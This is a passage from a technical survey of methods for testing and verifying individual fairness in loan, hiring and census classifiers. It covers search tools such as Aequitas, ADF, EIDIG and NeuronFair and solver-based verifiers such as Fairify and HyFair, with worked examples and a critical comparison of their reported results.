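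The same tree scored 77.2% for sex, marital status and race together, the highest reported figure for software designed to be fair. The paper's abstract lists 98% as the worst case for such software, but in the detailed results that score is for a standard classifier not designed to be fair, tested on country and race together. Both figures are for combinations of attributes, which give each person more counterparts and so more chances for a decision to differ.

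The standard classifiers typically discriminated less than the ones designed for fairness. But small differences between them may be noise. In a few cases the measured group score is higher than the causal score (8.9% against 7.2% for sex in one classifier). By the theorem described earlier, this is impossible for the true scores.

### Searching around the hits

Random sampling is a slow way to collect examples for engineers to study. At a rate of 0.39%, finding 10,000 discriminatory inputs requires testing about 2.6 million random applicants. Udeshi and colleagues designed Aequitas to find them faster by using robustness, the tendency of a model's output to change little when its input changes little. If the loan network rejects a woman at 31,000 dollars but approves her male counterpart, it will probably do the same at 31,100.

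Aequitas takes as input the range of each feature, the protected attributes and a threshold for how far two outputs may differ. In its global phase, it draws random inputs, tries every value of the protected attributes on each, and keeps the inputs for which the outputs differ by more than the threshold. In its local phase, it starts from each input it kept, raises or lowers one unprotected feature by one step, tests the result, and repeats from the new input.

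The simplest version of Aequitas randomly chooses which feature to change and in which direction. The semi-directed version learns which direction to favour. If lowering an applicant's savings produced another discriminatory input, it becomes slightly more likely to lower savings next time. The fully directed version also favours features whose changes have produced discriminatory inputs. On the small neural network, it found 10,000 discriminatory inputs in 208 seconds, while random testing took 6,157 seconds. Chen and colleagues credit Aequitas with introducing the two-phase framework, which most later search-based generators for individual fairness use.

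The local phase depends on the global phase finding a discriminatory input. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 500 random draws have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million is, even 1,000 draws have just a 0.1% chance of including one. Aequitas also keeps a single set of probabilities for all its starting points. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) objects that a feature may matter a great deal for one input and hardly at all for another.

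Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) tailored the search to each input in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*. They adapted symbolic execution, an established way to make tests reach different parts of a program. A tool runs the program on one input, records the condition met at each branch, reverses one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the revised set of conditions. In the hiring program described earlier, the applicant with rank 17 and 13 years of experience meets two conditions: rank above 5, and experience minus rank above −5. Reversing the second might give an applicant with rank 17 and 12 years of experience, whom the program rejects.

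A neural network has no such readable branches, so this method, which later papers call symbolic generation (SG), builds approximate ones. It uses LIME, an explanation tool that makes many small variations on an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simpler model to them. In SG the simpler model is a decision tree, and the applicant's path through it, for example "income above 30,000, savings below 5,000", supplies the conditions, each with a confidence value.

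SG divides the training data into clusters and takes its first inputs from each cluster in turn, for variety. It tests each input against its counterparts and computes the input's path. When it finds a discriminatory input, it reverses one low-confidence condition on an unprotected feature and keeps the rest, which should produce a similar applicant with the same problem. It also reverses high-confidence conditions to reach quite different applicants. The new inputs join a queue, with neighbours of discriminatory inputs at the front.

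Agarwal and colleagues compared SG with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, after removing duplicate tests produced by Themis's code. On average, 30.3% of SG's tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% of Themis's. On a fraud-detection dataset, however, SG found no discrimination in 656 tests, while Themis found three cases in 999.

The gain came mainly from searching near hits. In 10 of the 12 combinations, reversing high-confidence conditions contributed no tests, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well that part explores. The models were also logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks. SG's tree only approximates the model, and SG is slow because it has to compute an explanation and solve constraints for input after input.

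### Using the model's scores

A yes-or-no decision gives a search little information. If the loan network scores a man at 0.49 and his female counterpart at 0.44, it rejects both and the test passes, but the gap suggests that a similar pair may fail. The next two methods use these scores.

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA, which uses explanations only to choose the records its search starts from. ExpGA takes a dataset, the protected attributes and access to the model's scores. For each record, LIME ranks the features by importance to the prediction, and ExpGA keeps the record as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough. The researchers set the cut-off so that about a fifth of records qualified.

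The seeds become the first population of a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Each record gets a fitness value:

fitness(x) = |score of x as a man − score of x as a woman|

ExpGA draws a new population in which fitter records are more likely to appear, swaps runs of feature values between pairs of records, and gives each unprotected value a 5% chance of changing at random. It then checks every record for discrimination and starts the next round. When Fan and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration from the same seeds, no more than 6% of tests succeeded in any setting.

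The fitness value is an imperfect guide because it ignores the decision boundary. Scores of 0.90 and 0.70 give a fitness of 0.20 when both applicants get the loan, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give only 0.02 when just one does, which is a real failure. Swapping and changing values can also create implausible people. Other generators have this problem too. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) mentions LIMI, a later tool designed to produce more natural instances.

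Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, used the scores to estimate the network's gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each feature changes. White-box tools compute it from the network's weights. MAFT raises one feature at a time by a small step h and measures the effect:

gradient for feature i ≈ [score(x with feature i raised by h) − score(x)] / h

If raising income from 31,000 to 32,000 dollars moves the score from 0.44 to 0.47, the estimated gradient for income is 0.03 per thousand dollars. Estimating the gradient for an applicant with n features takes n + 1 predictions, one for the original applicant and one for each altered copy. MAFT saves time by sending the n altered copies to the model as one batch.

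The rest of MAFT follows EIDIG, a white-box method. In the global phase, it takes a seed from the clustered training data and finds the counterpart whose score differs most. If the pair already gets different decisions, it records a hit. Otherwise it estimates both gradients and changes the features that would move both scores towards the boundary. Suppose a man scores 0.44 and his female counterpart 0.38, and a higher income would raise both scores. MAFT increases their income until, ideally, the man crosses 0.5 before the woman does. The local phase instead mostly changes features with small gradients, so that the pair still gets different decisions.

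Wang and colleagues tried values of the step h from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10. The smallest values gave useless gradients because the change in score was too slight to measure, and the success rate dropped at 10. They recommend a step of 1, which is the smallest possible change in their data because every feature takes only whole-number values.

Across 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG, a difference that was not statistically significant, and ran 16% slower. Access to the weights therefore brought little advantage for this kind of search. However, MAFT needs the network's output scores. If a vendor's system returns only "loan" or "no loan", a small change to the input usually leaves the output the same, so the estimated gradient is zero and gives MAFT no direction to search in.

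### How the searches compare

Fan and colleagues gave ExpGA, Aequitas and SG an hour each on the same five-layer networks. These are the results for two of their six settings:

| Data and attribute | Method | Tests | Discriminatory inputs | Success rate | Seconds per discriminatory input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | ExpGA | 491,323 | 141,049 | 28.7% | 0.03 |
| Census, sex | Aequitas | 85,629 | 1,797 | 2.1% | 2.00 |
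| Census, sex | SG | 7,070 | 871 | 12.3% | 4.13 |
| Bank marketing, age | ExpGA | 46,802 | 27,099 | 57.9% | 0.13 |
| Bank marketing, age | Aequitas | 14,808 | 2,915 | 19.7% | 1.23 |
| Bank marketing, age | SG | 3,776 | 2,592 | 68.6% | 1.39 |

ExpGA found far more discriminatory inputs than SG in both settings. SG had the higher success rate on the bank data, but it ran so few tests that it found less than a tenth as many. ExpGA's success rate on that data overtook SG's when the researchers extended the run to two hours.

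MAFT's results come from a different experiment. It found nearly 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, but its speed was 28% lower. In a smaller trial against SG, it found about four times as many and was about 33 times as fast. The abstract gives only the larger figure from each comparison, so a reader could easily mistake "14.69×" and "32.58×" for gains over a single method.

Neither paper compares ExpGA with MAFT, and combining their results is risky because they report conflicting speeds for Aequitas relative to ADF, a gradient-based method. Fan and colleagues found that Aequitas took longer than ADF per discriminatory input in all six settings, and 14 times as long for sex in the census data. The averages from Wang and colleagues imply that Aequitas was more than twice as fast as ADF, but they had rewritten Aequitas and adjusted its search limits, and they describe its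 speed as extremely unstable. Rankings of these tools evidently depend on the implementation and settings as well as the method.

The number of queries matters when a vendor charges for each prediction or limits how many a customer can make, so a method that is fast on the tester's own computer may be expensive to use on a vendor's model. Themis and Aequitas query the model only for an input and its counterparts. SG adds a batch of queries whenever it computes an explanation, and ExpGA does so for each record it considers as a seed. The test counts in the table exclude these extra queries. For MAFT, one gradient takes 13 predictions on census data with 12 features and 138 on a medical dataset with 137 features, and each step of the global phase needs gradients for two people.

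Du and Chen improve such searches with an add-on called CausalFT. It estimates from the training data which unprotected feature the protected attribute affects most directly, such as marital status for age. During the search, the two people in a pair may differ in that feature as well as in the protected attribute. Afterwards, CausalFT keeps a person only if the test data contains a record that differs from theirs in the protected attribute alone. CausalFT improved the underlying generator in 93% of 1,296 cases, which covered both black-box and white-box tools.

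### Counting instances and estimating a rate

According to Du and Chen, fairness testing aims to find as many individual discriminatory instances as possible. The number found depends on the search as much as on the model, so a large number does not show that the model discriminates often. The three tools in the table tested the same kind of network for discrimination by sex on the same data. Their success rates were 28.7%, 12.3% and 2.1%, and none of these is an estimate of how often the network discriminates.

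Udeshi and colleagues report both kinds of figure for one model, a classifier that other researchers had designed to be fair. Fully directed Aequitas generated 357,375 inputs, of which 70.32% were discriminatory. The average over many random samples was 3.86% (95% confidence interval 3.76% to 3.95%).

The loan network shows where the difference comes from. A random income between 0 and 100,000 dollars falls in the gap between the two thresholds 2% of the time. A local search that starts at 31,000 dollars and moves in steps of 100 dollars stays in the gap for at least nine steps in either direction, and all of those tests fail. If the search can also vary features that hardly affect the decision, it can produce thousands more failures from the same gap, so ten thousand discriminatory inputs may have one cause or many.

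Random sampling can estimate the proportion of inputs that are discriminatory because every input has the same chance of being selected. By default, Themis gives equal weight to every combination of values in the schema, including combinations that no customer has, so a bank that wants the rate among its own customers has to supply applicants from its files. Themis accepts such a sample but gives no confidence level for the result, because the result's reliability depends on how well the files represent future applicants.

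Guided search works better when the bank needs failing pairs. One pair is enough to show that the network violates the bank's condition, and engineers can look for patterns in a large collection. If the search finds nothing, only its random draws support a claim about the rate. In Aequitas, the local phase then adds no evidence because it has no failing pair to start from.

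## Finding discriminatory inputs with gradients and neuron activations

A bank that trained its own loan network can test it with white-box tools, which use the network's weights to compute the gradient that MAFT has to estimate. Some of these tools also record how individual neurons respond to each applicant. Researchers designed these tools for neural networks, but Du and Chen adapted three of them to simpler models. For a random forest, for example, they replaced neuron activations with the model's own measure of each feature's importance.

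### How a gradient guides the search

A fairness tester takes the gradient of the network's score with respect to the applicant's features, which shows how the score changes as each feature changes. Training instead uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights, which the tester keeps fixed. Deep learning libraries compute the feature gradient by backpropagation, which works back from the output through each layer and gives the values for all features in one pass.

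Security researchers were already using input gradients to make adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from an ordinary one but get a different prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, applied the idea to fairness in a tool called ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder). A longer version of their paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, explains the method with a toy network. It has three inputs, of which the last is the protected attribute and can be 0 or 1. The first input, x<sub>0</sub>, affects the output y<sub>0</sub> by two routes, and each route's effect is the product of the weights along it:

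∂y<sub>0</sub>/∂x<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45

Raising the first input by 1 therefore raises the output by 0.45. Suppose the search starts from [0, 1, 0], and the network makes the same prediction for it and its counterpart, [0, 1, 1]. ADF picks the first input because its gradient is larger than the second's, and adds 1 because the gradient is positive. This gives [1, 1, 0], which ADF compares with [1, 1, 1].

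The toy network has no nonlinear functions, so the gradient is the same for both members of the pair. Each step moves both outputs equally, and the search can succeed only by moving the pair to where the decision boundary lies between them. In a real network the two gradients usually differ, so a step can also widen the gap between the outputs. Say a man scores 0.40 and his female counterpart 0.39, and an extra thousand dollars of income adds 0.04 to his score but only 0.01 to hers. If those gradients stay constant, an extra three thousand dollars raises his score to 0.52 and hers to 0.42, so only he gets the loan.

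### ADF's two phases

ADF has the same two phases as Aequitas, but gradients guide both. In the global phase it sorts the training data into four clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means, and takes seeds from each cluster in turn. For each seed it then repeats these steps, up to ten times:

1. Try every value of the protected attribute. If the prediction changes, save the input and go to the next seed.
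2. Otherwise, pick the counterpart whose score differs most from the seed's.
3. Compute the gradient for both.
4. Find the unprotected features whose two gradients have the same sign, and move each of them one unit in that direction.
5. Bring any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

ADF uses the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so a step that raises the loss usually pushes both people towards the boundary. An ordinary adversarial attack would push one of them and ignore the other. The ADF researchers explain that this is a problem because two people with nearly equal scores tend to cross the boundary together and still get the same decision. In their experiments on text, taking both people into account produced 18% to 22% more discriminatory inputs in the global phase than the attacks ADF was based on.

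The fourth step only partly serves the stated aim of driving the predictions apart. Changing a feature that raises the man's score and lowers the woman's would separate them fastest, but ADF does not change such a feature because its gradients for the two people have opposite signs. In practice, the rule moves both people towards the decision boundary and relies on one of them reaching it first.

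In a worked example from the census data, one round of ADF used gradients to select six unprotected features of a person to change. One was already at its minimum, so five changed, including weekly working hours, which went from 40 to 41. The person's native country was missing from the record, which was coded as 100. ADF lowered the code by one and then cut it to 39, the highest valid code, which gave the person a country. The model made different predictions for the resulting person as a woman and as a man. The range check keeps each value valid but doesn't ensure that the combination of values is likely.

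In the local phase the two predictions already differ, and ADF wants to keep them as they are, so it favours features with small gradients. If g<sub>i</sub> and g′<sub>i</sub> are the gradients of feature i for the two people, the chance of choosing that feature is

P(i) = [1 / (|g<sub>i</sub>| + |g′<sub>i</sub>|)] / Σ<sub>j</sub> [1 / (|g<sub>j</sub>| + |g′<sub>j</sub>|)]

where the sum runs over all unprotected features. With three features whose combined gradients are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chances are 59%, 29% and 12%. ADF moves the chosen feature up or down by one unit at random and tests the result. In the census example, working hours had a 61% chance of selection. ADF chose them and lowered them back to 40, and the pair still got different predictions.

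### How much ADF gained

The researchers tested ADF on 22 benchmarks, each a combination of dataset, model and protected attribute. Six used tables of census, credit or bank-marketing records, and the other 16 used online comments that the networks classified as toxic or not. They reported that ADF found 24.95 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier methods on tabular data and 2.68 times as many on text, "within a same reasonable time". However, each figure comes from a comparison with a single baseline, and neither comparison gave both methods the same amount of time.

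For tabular data the baseline was Aequitas. Both tools got 1,000 attempts in the global phase (600 on the small credit dataset) and 1,000 local attempts for every failing pair they found. ADF found from 6 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, for age in the credit data, to 43 times as many, for age in the census data. The average of the six ratios is 24.95. Many of Aequitas's attempts produced duplicates, which the researchers removed before counting.

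Most of ADF's advantage over Aequitas seems to come from the global phase. For sex in the census data, ADF found failing pairs in 334 of its 1,000 global attempts, and Aequitas in 37. Each extra pair adds another 1,000 local attempts, so this ninefold lead carries through to the total. When both tools started the local phase from the same pairs, ADF found 321 discriminatory inputs per 1,000 attempts and Aequitas found 189, a lead of only 1.7 times.

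Measured separately for speed, ADF needed on average 49% of the time Aequitas took to find 1,000 discriminatory inputs, and 15% of the time SG took. In a fixed amount of computer time, then, ADF would find about twice as many as Aequitas, not 25 times as many. Only the comparison with SG had a common time limit, 500 seconds, in which ADF found 6.5 times as many. ADF and SG had nearly the same success rate (42.8% and 41.5%), so ADF found more because it made more attempts.

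There was no earlier fairness tester for text to compare ADF with, so the researchers built a baseline that replaces random words with synonyms. ADF uses gradients to choose which word to replace. About 92% of the texts ADF generated in the local phase were discriminatory, against 83% for random replacement. But computing a gradient through a recurrent network, which reads a comment word by word, is slow, so random replacement reached 5,000 discriminatory texts sooner in 10 of the 16 settings and was slightly faster on average.

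### EIDIG and cheaper gradients

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, a tool that keeps ADF's two phases but makes the gradients more stable and computes them with less computation. Wang and colleagues, who built MAFT on top of EIDIG, describe three ways it differs from ADF.

EIDIG uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss. This skips one stage of backpropagation and links each change in a feature directly to the change in the output.

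In the global phase it adds momentum, which means that each step depends partly on earlier gradients. If g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at step t, EIDIG follows

m<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 × m<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>

Suppose the gradients for income at three successive steps are 0.20, 0.20 and −0.05. The values of m are then 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. Because m is still positive at the third step, the search keeps going in the same direction, where ADF would reverse direction. This helps it get past small bumps in the score that would otherwise trap it.

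In EIDIG's local phase, each step changes one feature by one unit, so the gradients hardly change from one step to the next. EIDIG therefore recalculates each feature's chance of being selected only about every five steps. Wang and colleagues found that EIDIG's success rate was slightly lower than ADF's, which they attribute to the out-of-date gradients.

The EIDIG researchers reported that their tool found 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and ran about 2.2 times as fast (a speedup of 121%). When Wang and colleagues compared EIDIG with ADF on 14 combinations of dataset and attribute, they saw no statistically significant difference in how many discriminatory inputs the two tools found, but their averages imply that EIDIG was about twice as fast.

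### NeuronFair and the neurons that react to the protected attribute

Backpropagation multiplies effects layer by layer, and in a deep network the product can shrink to almost nothing. If five layers each pass on a tenth of a change, only 0.00001 of it remains. This is known as the vanishing gradient problem, and it leaves the search with no useful direction. *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of the problem by starting the calculation from a layer inside the network.

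To choose the layer, NeuronFair feeds ordinary records and their counterparts through the network and measures how differently each neuron responds. For neuron k and N pairs, the average difference is

z<sub>k</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>k</sub>(x′<sub>i</sub>)|

where f<sub>k</sub> is the neuron's output, x<sub>i</sub> is a record and x′<sub>i</sub> is its counterpart. NeuronFair rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1. For each layer it then plots the share of neurons whose difference exceeds each possible threshold, and picks the layer with the largest area under the curve. Within that layer it needs a cut-off, and it takes the point where the threshold equals the share of neurons above it. If 33% of the neurons have a difference above 0.33, for instance, those are the "biased neurons".

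Like ADF, NeuronFair searches in a global and a local phase, but it uses the gradient to find feature changes that make the biased neurons respond more differently to the two people. This gradient passes through fewer layers, so it is faster to compute and less likely to vanish. NeuronFair also uses momentum, and it regularly adds a random 5% of the layer's neurons to the target so that the search does not keep finding the same kind of person.

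Zheng and colleagues report that setting the outputs of these neurons to zero reduced discrimination, which suggests that the neurons help to cause it. In a network trained on census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the discriminatory inputs generated by NeuronFair activated all 24 biased neurons, while those from EIDIG activated 18 and those from ADF activated 15. NeuronFair's result is unsurprising because its search targets those neurons. The generated inputs that turned out not to be discriminatory are more telling, because they activated none of the biased neurons, whichever tool had produced them.

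According to its abstract, NeuronFair finds 5.84 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier methods, but that average includes much weaker tools such as Aequitas. In the detailed results for eight combinations of dataset and attribute, it finds roughly 1.4 times as many as EIDIG on average and takes 79% as long per thousand discriminatory inputs. The lead again comes from the global phase. From the same starting pairs, NeuronFair's local phase found only 2.9% more than EIDIG's.

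NeuronFair found fewer discriminatory inputs than ADF or EIDIG on COMPAS data. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is their encoding of the records into 400 columns that are mostly zeros, which may have made gradients from the biased neurons less effective.

### Later comparisons

In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) reran all three white-box tools on 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. The average numbers of discriminatory inputs were almost equal, at 140,958 for ADF, 145,420 for EIDIG and 138,038 for NeuronFair. The individual results differ a good deal from those Zheng and colleagues reported.

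| Data and attribute | Experiment | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | Zheng and colleagues | 57,716 | 88,650 | 172,995 |
| Census, race | Quan and colleagues | 45,150 | 53,986 | 37,366 |
| Bank marketing, age | Zheng and colleagues | 167,361 | 197,341 | 302,821 |
| Bank marketing, age | Quan and colleagues | 236,844 | 257,761 | 198,884 |
| German credit, age | Zheng and colleagues | 236,551 | 239,107 | 255,971 |
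| German credit, age | Quan and colleagues | 197,949 | 229,846 | 217,692 |

NeuronFair ranks first in all three of the earlier comparisons and in none of the later ones, though it still clearly outperformed the other methods in some other settings, such as tests for sex bias on the credit data. Each team trained its own networks, and a method's rank evidently depends on the network as well as the method.

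Quan and colleagues also tested how to divide 100,000 local attempts among starting pairs. EIDIG found 15,438 discriminatory inputs with 1,000 attempts around each of 100 pairs, and 24,834 with 200 attempts around each of 500 pairs. ADF and NeuronFair improved by similar proportions. This fits the earlier papers, where the better tool usually did better because of its global phase.

They then used this finding to build GRFT, a tool that needs only the model's scores. GRFT runs a genetic algorithm from each seed, then changes features at random to find neighbours. The genetic algorithm can find many failing pairs per seed, whereas ADF stops at one. On the same 16 combinations, GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory inputs in 68 seconds, while EIDIG took more than three hours to find 145,420.

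This counts somewhat against gradients, but it does not show that they are useless. When Quan and colleagues replaced GRFT's random local phase with EIDIG's gradient-guided one, the number of discriminatory inputs found in a smaller run on census data rose from 13,079 to 23,039. The time also rose, from under 2 seconds to almost 12 minutes. Some of the extra time may come from the implementations, since GRFT tests its inputs in large batches and the gradient tools did not, although deep learning libraries can compute gradients in batches too.

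Gradient searches also miss many discriminatory inputs in fairer networks. Quan and colleagues retrained networks on data in which every record also appeared with its protected attributes changed. ADF then found an average of 979 discriminatory inputs per dataset and EIDIG 840, while GRFT found 7,217. The researchers suggest that a fairer network may have smoother gradients, which guide the search less. If a bank has already tried to repair its network, a low count from ADF may therefore not show that the repair worked.

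### Why the searches lead to the decision boundary

These methods all search along the model's decision boundary, because the two members of a failing pair lie on opposite sides of it. The same approach also works without gradients from the model. *Latent Imitator* (2023) presents LIMI, the black-box tool mentioned earlier, which constructs an approximate boundary and probes near it.

How close failing pairs lie to the decision boundary depends on how much the protected attribute affects the score. If changing an applicant's sex never moves the score by more than 0.02, both members of every failing pair must score between 0.48 and 0.52. If it can move the score by 0.40, they may score anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90. ADF tends to find pairs close to the boundary in both cases, because its global phase stops at the first failing pair, when one of the two people may have only just crossed the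 boundary.

This concentration makes the results harder to interpret, because almost any small change could flip a decision near the boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), a study of how fairness constraints affect robustness, starts from the observation that inputs near a boundary tolerate less noise than those further away. Suppose an applicant scores 0.501 as a man and 0.499 as a woman, at a point where an extra thousand dollars of income adds 0.03 to the score. The applicant's sex changes the decision, but so would a difference of about 67 dollars in income. The failing pair alone therefore does not show that the network treats sex differently from an irrelevant detail.

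Fairness and robustness are separate problems in principle. *fAux* (2022), which proposes another gradient-based test of individual fairness, notes that their formal conditions are nearly identical, but that a robustness test looks for weakness against abnormal inputs, while a fairness test looks for sensitivity to protected attributes. A search that moves both people in a pair to the decision boundary can find either problem, and *RobustFair* (2023) deliberately looks for changes that make a prediction wrong as well as changes that give the two people different predictions.

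The bank's condition forbids any change of decision when only sex changes, even in close cases, so refusing a loan to the woman at 0.499 violates it. But even thousands of failing pairs do not by themselves show that the network has learned to penalise women, because a network that is merely unstable near its decision boundary could also produce them. To tell the two apart, testers also need to change features that should not matter, as a control.

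The size of the effect is a useful first clue, and a white-box tester can find it with almost no extra computation by dividing the gap between the two scores by the gradient for income. In the pair above, being a man has the same effect as 67 dollars of extra income. In the network that lends to men with incomes from 30,000 dollars and to women with incomes from 32,000, it has the same effect as an extra 2,000 dollars, which is much harder to attribute to instability.

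## Proving that no discriminatory input exists

A search can find nothing even when a network has discriminatory inputs, and random sampling can only limit how common they might be. Verification, also called certification, tries to determine whether any exist among all the inputs in a stated range. A verifier encodes the network as a set of constraints and adds the requirement that two counterparts get different decisions. Any solution is a discriminatory pair, and if there is no solution, no such pair exists in that range.

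### A network as a set of constraints

Most of this work deals with networks whose units use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to one linear formula.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a hiring network small enough to check by hand. It takes an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and sex g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man):

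h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(2s + 1.2e + 0.5g)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7g)

output = 0.2h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

The network hires anyone whose output is above 0. To verify it, one writes it out twice, with g = 0 in one copy and g = 1 in the other, keeps s and e the same in both, and requires exactly one of the two outputs to be above 0. The first unit is always active. If the second is active in both copies, the outputs are

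woman: 0.6s − 0.16e

man: 0.6s − 0.16e − 0.6

With s = 1 and e = 3 these are 0.12 and −0.48, so the network hires the woman and rejects the man. If the scores are restricted to 4 and 5, the man's output is at least 0.6 × 4 − 0.16 × 5 − 0.6 = 1.0 and the woman's is higher, so the network hires both. It also hires both when the second unit is inactive in one or both copies. This proves that none of the 12 pairs with those scores is discriminatory. Six of the 30 possible pairs are discriminatory, all with scores of 1 or 2.

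An SMT solver, a program that solves combined logical and arithmetic constraints, can do this automatically. It returns a solution, a proof that there is none, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. Time is the main obstacle, because n units with two possible states each have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, and the second copy of the network doubles the number of units. For a network of 50 units, the two copies together have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but not always enough to finish in time.

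Engineers already had robustness verifiers, which check that small changes to a given input do not change the output. Applying such a tool to a whole range of applicants would mean proving that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful classifier. Fairness requires only that each person get the same decision as their counterparts with different protected attributes.

### Fairify

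In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) first gave the two-copy problem directly to the SMT solver Z3. They collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on bank-marketing, German credit and census data. Given 30 hours per network, Z3 reached an answer for only one of them.

Their tool, Fairify, makes the problem smaller in three steps:

1. It cuts the input space into regions by dividing features with wide ranges into intervals. This gave 510 regions for the bank data, 201 for the credit data and 16,000 for the census data.
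2. Within each region it looks for neurons that can never become active. It computes the highest value each neuron's weighted sum could reach, and if that is 0 or less, it deletes the neuron. For neurons that this leaves open, it asks the solver about one neuron at a time. On average this removed between 11% and 96% of the neurons, depending on the network.
3. It gives the reduced network to Z3 for up to 100 seconds per region.

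If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and whose values look small, then tries for another 100 seconds. This pruning can change the network's behaviour, so a resulting proof applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the pruned version instead, and report that the pruning caused no loss of accuracy.

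Fairify decided 19 of the 25 networks (76%) within 30 minutes each. It decided three more when given an hour, smaller regions and longer solver time limits. It found a discriminatory pair in each of these 22 networks and did not certify any whole network as fair. Proving fairness is harder because the proof has to cover every region. In the first experiment, Fairify finished all the regions in only three networks. For a census network with 221 neurons, it attempted eight of the 16,000 regions and decided none.

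The partial results are still useful. In one credit network, Fairify proved that 199 of the 201 regions contain no discriminatory pairs and found such pairs in the other two, so engineers know where to look.

### PyFair

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, explore the network one path at a time. Their tool is called "concolic" because it runs the network on concrete inputs while recording symbolic formulas for the condition that put each unit in its state. It then reverses conditions and solves for new inputs. SG, the black-box method described earlier, also does this, but it takes its conditions from a decision tree that approximates the network rather than from the network's own units.

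Their tool PyFair joins two copies of the network into one, whose output is 1 when the copies give different decisions. For the hiring network, it might start with a score of 5 and 5 years of experience, where both copies output "hire". If it then reverses the condition that the man's output is positive and keeps the others, 0.6s − 0.16e must be above 0 but no more than 0.6. A score of 1 with 3 years of experience meets this requirement and gives the discriminatory pair found above. If PyFair works through every possible path without finding different decisions, it has proved that no discriminatory input exists.

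PyFair was tested on 17 of Fairify's benchmark networks, with several protected attributes at once, and found discriminatory pairs in 15. The median time was about two and a half minutes, but one network took more than 11 hours. PyFair found no pair in the other two networks; one run timed out and the other ended after about 31 minutes. The 31-minute run was on the credit network in which Fairify had found pairs in two regions, so PyFair's failure to find one does not prove the network fair.

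To test whether PyFair could complete a proof, Huang and colleagues took five credit networks and set every weight leading out of the protected attribute to zero, which made the networks fair by construction. PyFair proved two of them fair, in 40 seconds and 1,798 seconds, and reached the 30-minute limit on the other three. The two it proved fair have about ten hidden neurons each, and the others have between 50 and 124.

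PyFair was more useful for checking repairs. Retraining a census network with examples from ADF or EIDIG cut its sampled rate of discriminatory inputs from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained version after four to seven hours.

### HyFair and the number of different outcomes

HyFair, which Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, introduced, replaces the SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming. This is a standard way to maximize a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 0 or 1 according to its state, and the solver looks for the person whose two copies have the largest difference in score:

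maximize |F(x, a) − F(x, a′)|

The network passes if the maximum difference in scores is at most 0.05. This condition differs from Fairify's. Scores of 0.60 and 0.70 violate it even though both applicants get the loan, and it allows scores of 0.49 and 0.51 even though only one applicant gets the loan.

HyFair found more discriminatory inputs than Fairify in 17 of 20 of Fairify's networks, again with 10 to 318 neurons and a 100-second solver limit. It found at least one in 18 networks, and in 13 of those it took less than six seconds on average to find the first. Akash and colleagues observe that Z3 tends to produce pairs that are close together, while their solver's pairs come from different parts of the input space.

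They describe the remaining two networks as certified fair, but this is doubtful because their own results show that Fairify found discriminatory pairs in both. In one network, the scores for a single person fell into about five separate bands on average, which also breaks HyFair's condition. The networks have 145 and 318 neurons, and the solver may have run out of time.

HyFair's more original contribution is a measure called k-discrimination. It counts how many distinct outcomes one person would receive across every combination of protected attributes, instead of comparing two counterparts. Scores count as distinct if they fall into different bands, each 0.05 wide.

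Suppose a loan network uses sex and five categories of race, so each applicant has ten versions. One applicant scores 0.48 in five versions and 0.52 in the other five. Another scores 0.12, 0.18, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.46, 0.58, 0.64, 0.73 and 0.81. A yes-or-no test reports discrimination for both applicants, since each gets the loan in some versions and not in others. But the first has only two distinct scores (k = 2), while the second has a different score for every combination of sex and race (k = 10).

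This lets engineers rank cases. For one census network with 90 combinations of protected values, HyFair's search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, about four of which reached the maximum k of 19. In six of the 12 census networks, it found a person whose score could land in any of the 20 bands.

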